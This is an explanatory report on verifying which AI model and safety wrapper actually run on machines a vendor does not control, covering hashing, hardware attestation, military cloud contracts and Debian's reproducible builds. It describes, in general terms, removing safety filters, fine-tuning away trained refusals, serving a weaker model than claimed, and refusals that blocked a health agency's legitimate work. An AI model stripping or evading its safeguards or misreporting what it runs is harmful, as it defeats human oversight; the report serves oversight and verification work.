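# Checking which AI model and safeguards run on devices the vendor does not control

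## What has to be checked, and by whom

AI models often run on machines that their makers do not own. A phone can hold a small language model, and a factory, ministry or army can keep a large one on a server in its own building. The vendor, the company that makes or supplies the model, says what the model is and how it is safeguarded. The device owner has the machine and can do things to it that the vendor cannot see. A verifier is anyone who wants evidence of what the machine actually runs, such as a user, customer, auditor, regulator or foreign state.

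That evidence has to cover the model's weights and any safety wrapper. The weights are the numbers, produced by training and stored in files, that determine how the model behaves. A safety wrapper is software around the model that screens its inputs, outputs or actions. Gathering this evidence is verification, which differs from monitoring. A regulator uses monitoring to learn what happened and verification to learn whether the monitoring report is true. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws this distinction in its survey of ways to govern AI models in use.

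### A server with no line to its maker

Google sells a version of its cloud that runs on the customer's premises without a connection to Google. According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, the hardware arrives in ready-built racks. Someone downloads the software on a connected computer, carries it in on an external hard drive or thumb drive, and verifies its integrity inside. The platform offers Google's own Gemini models and open models. Tarre (2026) reports in *Google expands on-premises AI for sovereign data needs* that Google says it cannot remotely shut down the disconnected version.

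Suppose a manufacturer uses such a server to run a Gemini model for its production staff. If the same model ran in Google's own cloud, Google could monitor much of its use. Google Cloud says it uses automated classifiers to look for breaches of its use policies. When they flag suspicious activity, Google may log the customer's prompts and keep them for up to 90 days. Authorised employees may read the flagged prompts and contact the customer, who can lose access for severe or repeated abuse. However, customers with a master agreement are exempt from this logging by default, and others can apply to opt out. Google logs every prompt and response for models it classes as "Advanced AI", including all versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and keeps them for up to 30 days.

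None of this reaches the factory's server. Prompts and answers stay in the building, and Google would get no signal if somebody there swapped the model or turned off a filter. Google at least knows what it shipped, while a regulator knows only what Google and the factory choose to tell it.

Phones present the same problem on a larger scale. Google's *Bring state-of-the-art agentic skills to the edge with Gemma 4* (2026) describes a model that runs entirely on the device and, on some devices, uses less than 1.5 gigabytes of memory. Gemma 4 is an open-weight model, so anyone may download the files. After that, the developer cannot observe the model's use from a central point or retract it, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes.

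In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively sycophantic and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it released. People download that model more than three million times a month, and nobody can recall the copies.

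### Safeguards inside the weights and around them

A user whose request fails usually cannot tell whether the model refused because of how training shaped its weights, or a separate program blocked the request or the answer. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes the filters on Gemini as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behaviour. Removing the filters leaves the same model, with any tendency to refuse that it learned in training.

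Someone who holds usable copies of the files can change either layer. A wrapper is ordinary software, and its user can run the model without it. Casper and colleagues and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) both call disabling such filters trivial. Trained refusals take more work to remove, but further training, known as fine-tuning, can remove them. Thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards are in circulation, and Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. Even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can bring out harmful behaviour in a model that was relatively safe when released. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is the few who have both.

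If fine-tuning has rewritten the weights, comparing the file with the original will reveal the change. Removing the wrapper leaves the weights unchanged, so a verifier who checks only the weights will miss it.

### Four questions

What a verifier can ask about the factory's server comes down to four questions, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. Does the published program match its source code?
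2. Is the file on the device the published one?
3. Did that file produce this answer?
4. Did the safety wrapper act on it?

Programmers write and review source code, but the machine runs a compiled program, which is much harder to read. A careful review of the source is of little use if the program was built from something else. Some projects make their builds reproducible, so that anyone can compile the source and check that the result is bit-for-bit identical to the program. This can confirm that a wrapper, or the software that runs the model, was built from the reviewed source. It does not work for the weights. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that no independent party can recompute a trained model and spot tampering from a mismatch. A verifier therefore has to take the weights as the vendor published them.

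A model's name does not identify one file, so reading the name is not enough to check whether a device holds the published file. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues that a safety claim concerns one particular configuration and that the usual identifiers fail to identify it. For example, to fit Gemma 4 into a phone's memory, Google's software supports weights stored at 2-bit and 4-bit precision. Storing weights at lower precision, called quantization, produces a different file with much the same name. A safety test of the full-precision file does not automatically apply to the quantized one.

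A server can also store the right model file but answer from a different model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) explains why a company that hosts a model might do this. A smaller or heavily quantized model costs less to run, and a variant with weakened safety training refuses less often, which causes less friction with users. Similarly, the wrapper can be intact on the disk without having screened the answer in question.

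Answering yes to all four questions would not show that the safeguard works well. The verifier would know that a certain filter screened a certain answer, but the filter might miss most of what it is meant to catch. Kemal Bicakci, a computer scientist who designed a checkable system for scoring grant proposals with AI, writes in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) that a poorly trained model will pass every such check and still produce poor evaluations. *Modelstamp* (2026), which presents a tool for checking model files before a program opens them, likewise states that a pass is no evidence that the file is benign or safe to execute. Only testing can show whether a safeguard works, and the four questions establish whether the version tested is the one now running.

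### From a hash to an attestation

The simplest tool is the hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, one of the two kinds in Google's instructions for air-gapped systems, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing any bit of the file changes the result. The factory's technician computes the hash of the file on the thumb drive and compares it with the value Google supplied. If they match, the file arrived intact, but the technician must be sure that the value itself came from Google.

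A digital signature deals with that. The vendor keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. It signs the file's hash with the secret key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file. The technician must already have the right public key, and every check described here similarly depends on something the verifier accepts without further proof.

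Both tools are also reliable only if an honest person runs the check. A regulator in another city cannot count on that, because the owner controls the server, including the program that reports the hash. Attestation instead has the hash reported by a part of the machine that the owner is not supposed to be able to alter. This part is often a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the hardware isolates from everything else on the computer, including the operating system. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory so that other software cannot read it. Intel, AMD and Arm all have TEE designs.

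On such a machine, the processor loads the software into the TEE and computes a hash of it, called the measurement. In Bicakci's design, the measurement covers the program that runs the model, the weights (or a verifiable pointer to them), the prompt template and the security settings. The processor then uses a key protected by the hardware to sign a statement containing the measurement and a nonce, an unpredictable number that the verifier has just sent. The nonce prevents anyone from passing off an old statement as a new one. The verifier checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker's certificate and that the nonce matches the one it sent. Finally, it compares the measurement with the reference value, the published hash of the approved software.

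The participants have standard names, which come from the Internet Engineering Task Force, a body that develops many of the internet's technical standards. Its *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes an architecture for remote attestation that does not depend on any one processor or protocol. The document is informational and not a formal standard.

| Role in RFC 9334 | What it does | For the factory's server |
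|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces Evidence, a set of claims about its own state | The server |
| Endorser | Vouches that the Attester can measure and sign securely | The chip maker |
| Reference Value Provider | Supplies the values to compare the claims with | The vendor, or an auditor |
| Verifier | Appraises the Evidence and issues an Attestation Result | A checking service |
| Relying Party | Decides what to do on the strength of the result | A regulator or customer |

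One organisation can hold several of these roles. A regulator that appraises the Evidence itself and then acts on the result is both Verifier and Relying Party, though in ordinary speech it is just called the verifier. Nothing on the machine measures the lowest layer, so the verifier has to rely on the manufacturer, as Endorser, to vouch for it. Birkholz and colleagues call such a component a root of trust.

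In their worked example, a program in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it. The bootloader then measures the core of the operating system before starting that, and the chain can continue to an application. This order keeps each layer from reporting on itself. It also means that if the chain ends at the operating system, a verifier learns nothing about the weights or the safety wrapper.

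A matching measurement shows what the machine loaded, but not what produced a given answer. To show that too, Bicakci has the software inside the TEE hash each input and output and sign the record with a key that it generated there and that the attestation certifies. NVIDIA documents the functions needed for this on its H100 and B200 chips, but none of the four vendors whose interfaces *Beyond Training* examined offers them to customers through those interfaces. The survey attributes this to product decisions, not missing technology.

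Timing is a further difficulty for machines without a network connection. As Birkholz and colleagues describe, a device can save the measurements it took at start-up until it next reaches a network and receives a nonce. The nonce then proves when the device signed the measurements, but gives little information about when it took them. For a server that never connects, somebody has to carry the nonce in and the Evidence out, or the checking service has to run inside the building.

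With Google's connected product, the customer buys and maintains the machine while Google manages the software, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. The model runs inside trusted execution environments that must continuously attest to Google. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes in a row, the system shuts down the virtual machines that host the model until the connection returns, Google Cloud states. Attestation is effective only when it is backed by a consequence like this shutdown. A verifier who only logs the results where nobody checks them does nothing for security, according to Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026).

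### Who is distrusted

The easiest attacker to defend against is a third party who tampers with the software before or after it reaches the machine. The vendor and owner are then on the same side, so the vendor can be trusted to sign the file and the owner to check the signature. A trusted execution environment (TEE) also protects against people with privileged access. For proprietary models on a customer's hardware, NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists threats that its system guards against, including a host administrator reading the model's memory and an attacker copying unencrypted weights off the disk.

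A signature alone does not protect against an owner who alters the device, because the owner decides whether anyone checks it. The evidence has to come from something on the device that the owner cannot influence. Birkholz and colleagues say that in many cases the owner, such as the user of a mobile phone, must be unable to modify the attesting component or extract its keys, since anyone with the keys could forge evidence. They also describe a manufacturer who wants to hide a machine learning model from attackers, "potentially the customer themselves". The manufacturer ships the model encrypted and releases the key only after the device passes attestation. All of this depends on the hardware resisting someone with physical access to it. NVIDIA excludes physical attacks from what its system protects against, which matters much more in an owner's basement than in a guarded data centre.

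If a vendor overstates its claims, the weak point becomes the reference value, the hash against which the device's software is checked. When the vendor supplies both the software and the hash, a match shows only that the device runs what the vendor shipped. NVIDIA accordingly lists a malicious software image from the model provider among the threats its system does not protect against. The Trusted Computing Group considers a hash meaningful only once it is tied to something real, such as an audit. It also suggests publishing the programs, backed by a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, but concedes that a log does not guarantee that anyone inspected the software. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest when the organisation being checked keeps the list of approved hashes, and would rather have a regulator, a standards body or a consortium keep it.

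Measures against one party can make it harder to check another. Encryption that hides the weights from a dishonest device owner also prevents a customer who doubts the vendor from opening the weights file and testing it independently. NVIDIA proposes that the parties agree in advance on signed files, measurements and rules for releasing keys, and add source review, an outside audit or evidence from reproducible builds where the stakes are high.

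A foreign state may distrust both the vendor and the owner, which may be the same organisation, as when an army runs a model it trained itself. The reference value and the root of trust then have to come from someone else. This makes the check depend heavily on the chip maker, and Bicakci warns that a state with detailed knowledge of a processor's design may be able to forge attestations that an ordinary attacker could not.

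## Military agreements: keeping the model in the cloud so that its use can be checked

A vendor avoids much of this trouble by keeping the model's weights on servers it controls. The customer sends requests over a network, and the vendor runs its own safeguards between the customer and the model. OpenAI describes such an arrangement in its agreement with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The agreement, signed on February 27, 2026, lets the military use OpenAI's models on classified networks.

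Hours earlier, the Department had declared OpenAI's rival Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). Anthropic had refused to drop its bans on using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The Department wanted a contract that permitted every lawful use.

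OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" but says it can enforce its own limits by other means. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The models run only in the cloud, not on edge devices (computers at the place of use, such as one on board a drone). OpenAI operates the models' "safety stack" and keeps full discretion over it. OpenAI employees with security clearances work alongside government staff. OpenAI says this set-up lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines.

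### What OpenAI can do in the cloud

The only checking tool OpenAI names is the classifier, a smaller model that monitors a larger one and may block what it does. In the cloud, OpenAI can run classifiers on the military's requests and update them when they miss something. On a drone or a field laptop, it would have to ship the classifier with the model and rely on the owner to leave it switched on. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) reports that Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, considers such technical controls often more reliable than contract clauses. Mulligan adds that the contract lets OpenAI keep improving both the models and the safety stack. Bloomberg Government notes that a cloud system is also easier to cut off if something goes wrong.

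OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, so a cloud-only rule excludes such weapons without anyone having to check. This is true of a weapon that has to work without a connection. But an unnamed source quoted by Glover says that much of the work before a strike, such as identifying and tracking targets, runs on large models in the cloud. Mass surveillance involves so much data that it would have to run there anyway. The cloud-only rule therefore does not exclude surveillance, and preventing it depends entirely on the classifiers, the cleared staff and the contract.

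The contract is looser than OpenAI's red line, which is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The published clause says that the system will not "independently direct" them, but it applies only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen the limit. Even so, a classifier built to enforce the red line would have to flag requests that the contract allows.

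After heavy criticism, the parties added new language on March 2. It bars the military from "intentionally" using the system for domestic spying on Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. OpenAI says the Department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using the service. In *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), a former Pentagon official told The Intercept that the word "intentional" would let the military call a violation a mistake. The word also makes the rule harder to check. A classifier can record that an analyst asked for a summary of location data, but the request may not show whose data it is or why the analyst wants it.

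### What is public about the classified network

OpenAI has published only excerpts of the contract. The Intercept notes that the company has not explained what the safety stack contains or how a few engineers could oversee an organisation of more than two million service members. When a member of the public pressed for the contract's wording, Mulligan replied that she did not agree she had to share it. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Department of Justice, told The Intercept that only releasing the contract would settle the matter.

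In September, The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract records through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. Its *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes an amendment dated February 27 under which OpenAI's engineers may work in combatant commands and other "warfighting support settings". The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section, so outsiders cannot tell who reads the classifiers' alerts, whether any record leaves the classified network, or what follows an alert. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke it.

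These details matter because a vendor can't necessarily see how its model is used in a cloud. Google's air-gapped product, for example, is a cloud with no connection to Google. A closer parallel is Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, which the Department had used since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. A monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but it could not intervene and Anthropic could not see the scores, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

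Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told a federal appeals court in an April filing that it had no visibility into its deployed models and no "kill switch". Reporters later asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he did not know.

OpenAI says its arrangement is better because other companies reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. The difference is substantial if OpenAI's staff can read the alerts and change the classifiers on the classified network, but so far the only evidence that they can is OpenAI's own statements.

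### Google's filters and the agreements of May 2026

Google signed its own agreement for classified work on April 27. Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg News that Google had amended its contract to give the Pentagon access to its models through an API, an interface for sending requests. The terms are known mainly from a report in The Information, a technology news outlet. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) relays the report's main finding, that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own.

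Under the agreement, as quoted by ClearanceJobs, the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons and "should not be used for" either "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, commenting as an outsider, told ClearanceJobs that Google cannot see how the military uses its models on a classified network. Google's own statement is less clear on this point, describing access to its commercial models, "including on Google infrastructure", on industry-standard terms.

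A clause of this kind affects every check that compares software with an approved version, however much Google can see. If the government asks for a weaker filter and Google supplies it, the weaker filter becomes the approved version, and an attestation would correctly show a match. Someone who had tested the filter on Google's public service could not tell from that match how the military version behaves.

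On May 1 the Department announced agreements with a wider group of seven companies, according to DW: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that makes open-source models. Oracle joined a few hours later. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explains that the companies' systems may run on networks at Impact Level 6, which handle secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. Some companies had not yet finalised their contracts.

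The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives the purpose as "lawful operational use" and mentions no filters, monitoring or red lines. It stresses that the Department wants to avoid depending on any single vendor. Emil Michael, the Department's chief technology officer, told CNBC that the new suppliers included open-source providers as well as companies with proprietary models. This limits how widely OpenAI's approach can be used, because if the Department runs an open model on its own servers, it owns the devices and is the only party able to check what runs on them.

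### A clause about refusals

The records The Intercept obtained also included a contract version numbered P00003. It required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as models designed for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to the contents of P00003.

OpenAI denies this. Its spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the Department, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the final agreement does not contain it (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). A Department spokesperson also said that the phrase is not in any active contract with OpenAI.

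The government changed its account of whether the document was the final contract. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later the lawyer said that it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. The February 27 amendment has the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the government blacked out the text beneath it. The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, has not shown that the clause stayed in the final version, and neither OpenAI nor the Department has produced text showing that it was dropped.

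Even by OpenAI's account, the Department asked for a model that rarely refuses, which is hard to reconcile with Mulligan's statement in March that the Department "was not asking us to modify how our models behave".

The form of such a model is less certain. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, takes the phrase to mean few or no safeguards. It could also mean a model that has lost some trained refusals but still runs behind OpenAI's classifiers. OpenAI has said that it does not supply "guardrails off" models or models without safety training, but supplying a model with fewer refusals might still be consistent with that statement. Either way, the change would be in the weights, so an outsider who knew only that OpenAI ran the model in its own cloud with its safety stack switched on could not detect it.

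### The government's reasons for wanting control

A military has good reasons to want fewer refusals. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Filters designed for the public will sometimes block a health agency asking about pathogens or an intelligence analyst asking about weapons, and the vendor may not know enough about the work to distinguish legitimate requests from harmful ones.

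The Department argues more broadly that decisions on the use of force belong to an elected president and to officials who are legally accountable for them, and that a company's terms of service carry no such authority. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to accept this division of responsibility. According to Newser's *Altman to OpenAI Staff*, he told staff that the Department would let OpenAI build the safety systems it considers necessary, but that operational decisions are Hegseth's.

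The government also raised a practical worry in court, arguing that Anthropic might "pull the plug" at any time because of its views on AI safety, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) puts it. This accusation against Anthropic was weak. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic has no backdoor into deployed models, and in August it ruled the designation before it unlawful, in part as retaliation for the company's public criticism. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) and Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) report that in September an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, which had a different legal basis. The court held, by two votes to one, that the Department had sufficient grounds to see a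 national security risk in keeping Claude in its systems.

The worry applies more strongly to the arrangement OpenAI describes. OpenAI can enforce its red lines because it can update classifiers and block requests during a deployment. A vendor with that power, which the government feared Anthropic had, can also interrupt a military operation, by mistake or on purpose.

It also complicates the Department's own checks. The published contract language requires rigorous testing of any AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems before deployment. If OpenAI then changes the model or the safety stack, the military is no longer using exactly the system it tested. The military needs to know which version is running, but it may have no way to find out. The Brennan Center questions whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to monitor proprietary AI systems.

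Nobody outside the two parties has even that much access. Congress could require wider access, but Axios reported in April that lawmakers were far from passing any rules on military AI. Proposed treaty checks on AI-enabled weapons would have to work for foreign governments, but none of these agreements gives those governments any evidence.

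## Debian: rebuilding software to compare it with its source

The military agreements leave outsiders with nothing they can check for themselves. By contrast, Debian, a free operating system maintained by volunteers, publishes compiled programs together with their source code. Anyone can therefore try to check whether a published program matches its source, which is the first of the four questions.

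Most users install the compiled version of a program without trying to compare it with its source. Levsen (2026) said in *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk at a Debian conference in Hamburg, that nobody really knows how the two correspond, including the people who did the compiling. An attacker who gets into the build machine can add code that appears nowhere in the source. Attackers did this to SolarWinds, an American maker of network software, a case that *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* (Cannon, 2026) cites as evidence that the danger is real.

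### How a rebuild works

To reproduce a build, a second party needs the same source code, build environment and instructions. The environment matters because two versions of a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, can produce different output from the same source. So when one of Debian's machines compiles a package, it also writes a .buildinfo file that lists the exact versions of the compiler and other tools it used.

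The rebuilder fetches the source and the .buildinfo file, installs the listed tool versions from an archive of old packages, and compiles the source again. If the hash of the result matches the hash of the package that Debian distributes, the two files are identical. To hide a change made during the build, an attacker would have to compromise the rebuilder's machine in the same way as Debian's.

The website reproduce.debian.net has been rebuilding Debian's packages this way since late 2024. Levsen counted five or six such services for Debian and urged the audience to start more, asking "do you really want to put all your trust in me". The services do not yet have a public log for comparing their results.

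### Why honest builds differ

Most mismatches have ordinary causes. Many build tools write the current time into the program, so builds made at different times differ. The published remedy is a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which gives every tool the same fixed date, usually that of the last change to the source. Other tools record the path of the build folder. Developers can have the compiler leave that path out, or the rebuilder can use the same folder.

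Builds can also differ because a program that packs files into an archive may add them in whatever order the disk returns them. Sorting the list first fixes this. Developers find such faults with disorderfs, a tool that deliberately scrambles the order. Another tool, diffoscope, unpacks two mismatched files and shows where they differ.

Some causes of mismatches take longer to show up. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates this work across many operating systems, describes one involving the text-search program grep. A rebuilding service for Arch Linux, another free operating system, had marked grep as reproducible, but a user's later rebuild did not match. The build was downloading translations from the internet, which had presumably changed in the meantime.

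The July 2026 report from Reproducible Builds summarises a study of this decay at F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps. Researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had once rebuilt exactly. They could still build 83% of them, and 94% of those matched, or about 78% of the total. Missing components caused most of the failures. An auditor checking a device some years after its software came out may need an archive of the build tools as well as the source.

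### Debian's rule and its figures

When Debian first rebuilt its packages in bulk in September 2013, 24% were reproducible. Fixes to a few widely shared tools raised that to 67% within four months, according to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026).

Debian began enforcing reproducibility on May 9, 2026. Its *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian's software now blocks new packages from entering "testing", the branch that will become the next release (Debian 14, or "forky"), if reproduce.debian.net cannot reproduce them. It also blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible.

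Packages that were already in testing and never matched may stay for now. Gevers (2026) of the release team added that a maintainer who cannot fix a package can ask for an exception and explain why. The team also exempts the small packages that the Debian installer uses, and it can ignore results for particular types of processor. Levsen expects the team to be fairly liberal for forky and proposed zero unreproducible packages as a goal for the following release.

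The most quoted figure comes from Rudra (2026), in *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory*. In May, 23,731 architecture-independent packages in forky matched and 414 did not, a rate of 98.29%. Architecture-independent packages are those that work on any processor, such as scripts, fonts and documentation. The figure therefore leaves out programs compiled for a particular processor, where there is more room to hide something. Levsen's figures from the same week include them:

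| Debian branch | Architecture-independent packages that matched | Packages for amd64 (ordinary PCs and servers) that matched |
|---|---|---|
| forky (next release) | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| trixie (current release) | 91.7% | 95.6% |
| Security updates for trixie | 82.9% | 82.7% |

Most careful administrators run trixie rather than forky, and in trixie 2,001 source packages had architecture-independent parts that did not match. The security updates had the lowest match rate, although they include only a few dozen packages. On less common processors, such as RISC-V, about 91% of forky's packages matched.

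The service covers only two sections of Debian's archive, and neither includes NVIDIA's proprietary graphics driver, which many AI servers need. Even if one did, nobody outside NVIDIA could rebuild the driver without its source. The percentages also count every package equally, although an attacker needs only one important package. On an example system in Levsen's talk, 60 of the 2,268 installed packages were not reproducible.

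Reproducible Builds also tests packages under deliberately varied build conditions, which gives a lower figure for forky. In that test, 95.4% of forky's amd64 packages were reproducible, 3.3% were not, and most of the rest failed to build. Debian's rule uses the easier test, which repeats the original conditions, as LWN's *Debian to require reproducible builds* points out. Gevers defends this choice on the grounds that only the easier test covers the files users install. The varied builds can reveal fragile software but not a compromised Debian build machine, because they are not compared with what that machine produced.

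### Harmful source and dishonest compilers

Insecure software stays insecure when it builds reproducibly, as Levsen told the conference. A recent example is xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, disclosed that the two latest versions of xz contained a backdoor. One of the project's maintainers had added it to the official source release. Debian had already compiled those versions for its testing and unstable branches, and its build machines had worked correctly. A rebuild from the same release would have produced the same backdoored program with matching hashes.

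Comparing the release archive with the project's public repository might have helped, because part of the malicious code was in the archive but not in the repository, where other programmers could see each change. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences have since built VCAligner, a tool that traces the files in a release back to the repository, and tested it on 2,984 Python packages. According to Reproducible Builds, matching releases by their version labels would have left reviewers with 10.3 million changes to examine, and VCAligner reduced this to under 65,000. The tool offers no protection when the harmful code is also in the repository, so someone would have to find it by reading the code.

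Rebuilding in Debian's way would not expose a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor to certain programs, because the rebuilder installs the same compiler version that Debian used and gets the same backdoor. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described such a compiler in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Its hidden code also copies itself into any new compiler that someone builds with it, so the backdoor persists even though the source code of the programs and compilers looks clean.

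LWN counts XcodeGhost, from 2015, as the first real attack of this kind. A tampered copy of Apple's programming tools added malicious code to some 4,000 apps in Apple's store, though the apps' developers had written nothing harmful.

David A. Wheeler, a computer security researcher, worked out a test for compiler backdoors called diverse double-compiling. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting program to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler matches its source and its build is reproducible, the final result is bit-for-bit identical to the suspect compiler. To pass this test, an attacker would have to plant a matching backdoor in both compilers.

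Bootstrappable builds do without a ready-made compiler. The builder starts with a program small enough for a person to read in full, uses it to build a slightly more capable one, and repeats the process until it produces a modern compiler. In 2023 the developers of GNU Guix, another free operating system, completed such a chain starting from a program of 357 bytes. A newer project, pnut, is a C compiler that can start from readable source files and any standard command shell, according to the February 2026 report from Reproducible Builds. The builder still has to trust the processor and operating system that run the first step, but this requires much less trust than using a ready-made compiler with millions of lines of code.

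### What the device runs

Even a perfect rebuild is evidence only about the file that the rebuilder compared, and that file can change on its way to the user. According to the October 2025 report from Reproducible Builds, Google's Play Store made small changes to the messaging app Signal before delivering it, so the copy on a phone no longer matched the one that outsiders could build.

The device owner can also replace the file after it arrives. Levsen recommends a Debian command that lists which packages on a computer are reproducible. It helps an honest owner, but someone who had altered the computer could also alter the command's output.

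The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported this weakness in a voting machine in *Vulnerabilities Affecting Dominion Voting Systems ImageCast X* (2022). The machine can display a hash of its installed application, which officials might compare with the approved value. CISA found that this display relied on the machine to report on its own software, so a malicious application could go unnoticed. CISA had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw in an election, and Dominion told the agency that later software versions fixed it.

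A reproducible build would have given those officials a reference value that they could trace to source code, but it would not have helped them, because the number on the screen would still have come from the machine under suspicion. Some phones already offer attestation, which is meant to provide a trustworthy measurement of the software a device is running.

### Rebuilding AI software

An auditor with the source code and a record of the build environment could rebuild the program that runs the model on the factory's server and the safety wrapper's code. If the vendor keeps the source secret, only people to whom it gives access can do this. If the wrapper includes a classifier, the auditor could not learn how the classifier was trained by rebuilding the code around it.

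AI software is far behind Debian in reproducible builds. Much of it is written in Python and distributed through the Python Package Index, which has no defined way to do them, as Cannon points out. Dietrich and colleagues studied 12,180 popular releases from the index, using two automated rebuilding tools. Only 15.4% of the first tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of the second's were identical to the published packages, according to the July report. The researchers then wrote a program that ignores differences it can show to be harmless. Among rebuilds that had used equivalent source, this let them accept 60.2% of the first tool's and 78.9% of the second's. A verifier who accepts these has to trust the program's rules about what is harmless.

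Companies often ship server software as container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. These images are reproducible even less often. The February report summarises a study of 2,000 public projects with instructions for building such an image. Only 56% of the projects produced an image, and 2.7% of those images were reproducible by default. Changes to the build settings raised the reproducible share to about 21%.

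If software can't be rebuilt exactly, a vendor could instead attest to how it was built. Kettle, a system that André Arko and Amean Asad published in May 2026, compiles software inside a trusted execution environment. The hardware signs a record of the source, the tools and the hash of the result. Nobody has to repeat the build, but the verifier has to trust the chip maker, whereas Debian's users can rely on a second builder.

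### Repeating a training run

Training produces weights as compiling produces a program, but until recently nobody could repeat a large training run exactly. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. If a machine keeps four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 0.4s together first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 1,001. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums among thousands of small units, and different GPU models split them differently. Over a long training run, the tiny rounding differences lead to different weights.

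In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model that avoids this. Their company, Gensyn, wrote RepOps, a library of operations that always adds numbers in the same order and rounds them the same way on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors. A single published number determines the order of the training data, however many machines take part. The team published the data, the training code, a hash for every step and a copy of the weights for every hundredth step. Anyone can replay a step on a consumer machine and check that the result matches exactly.

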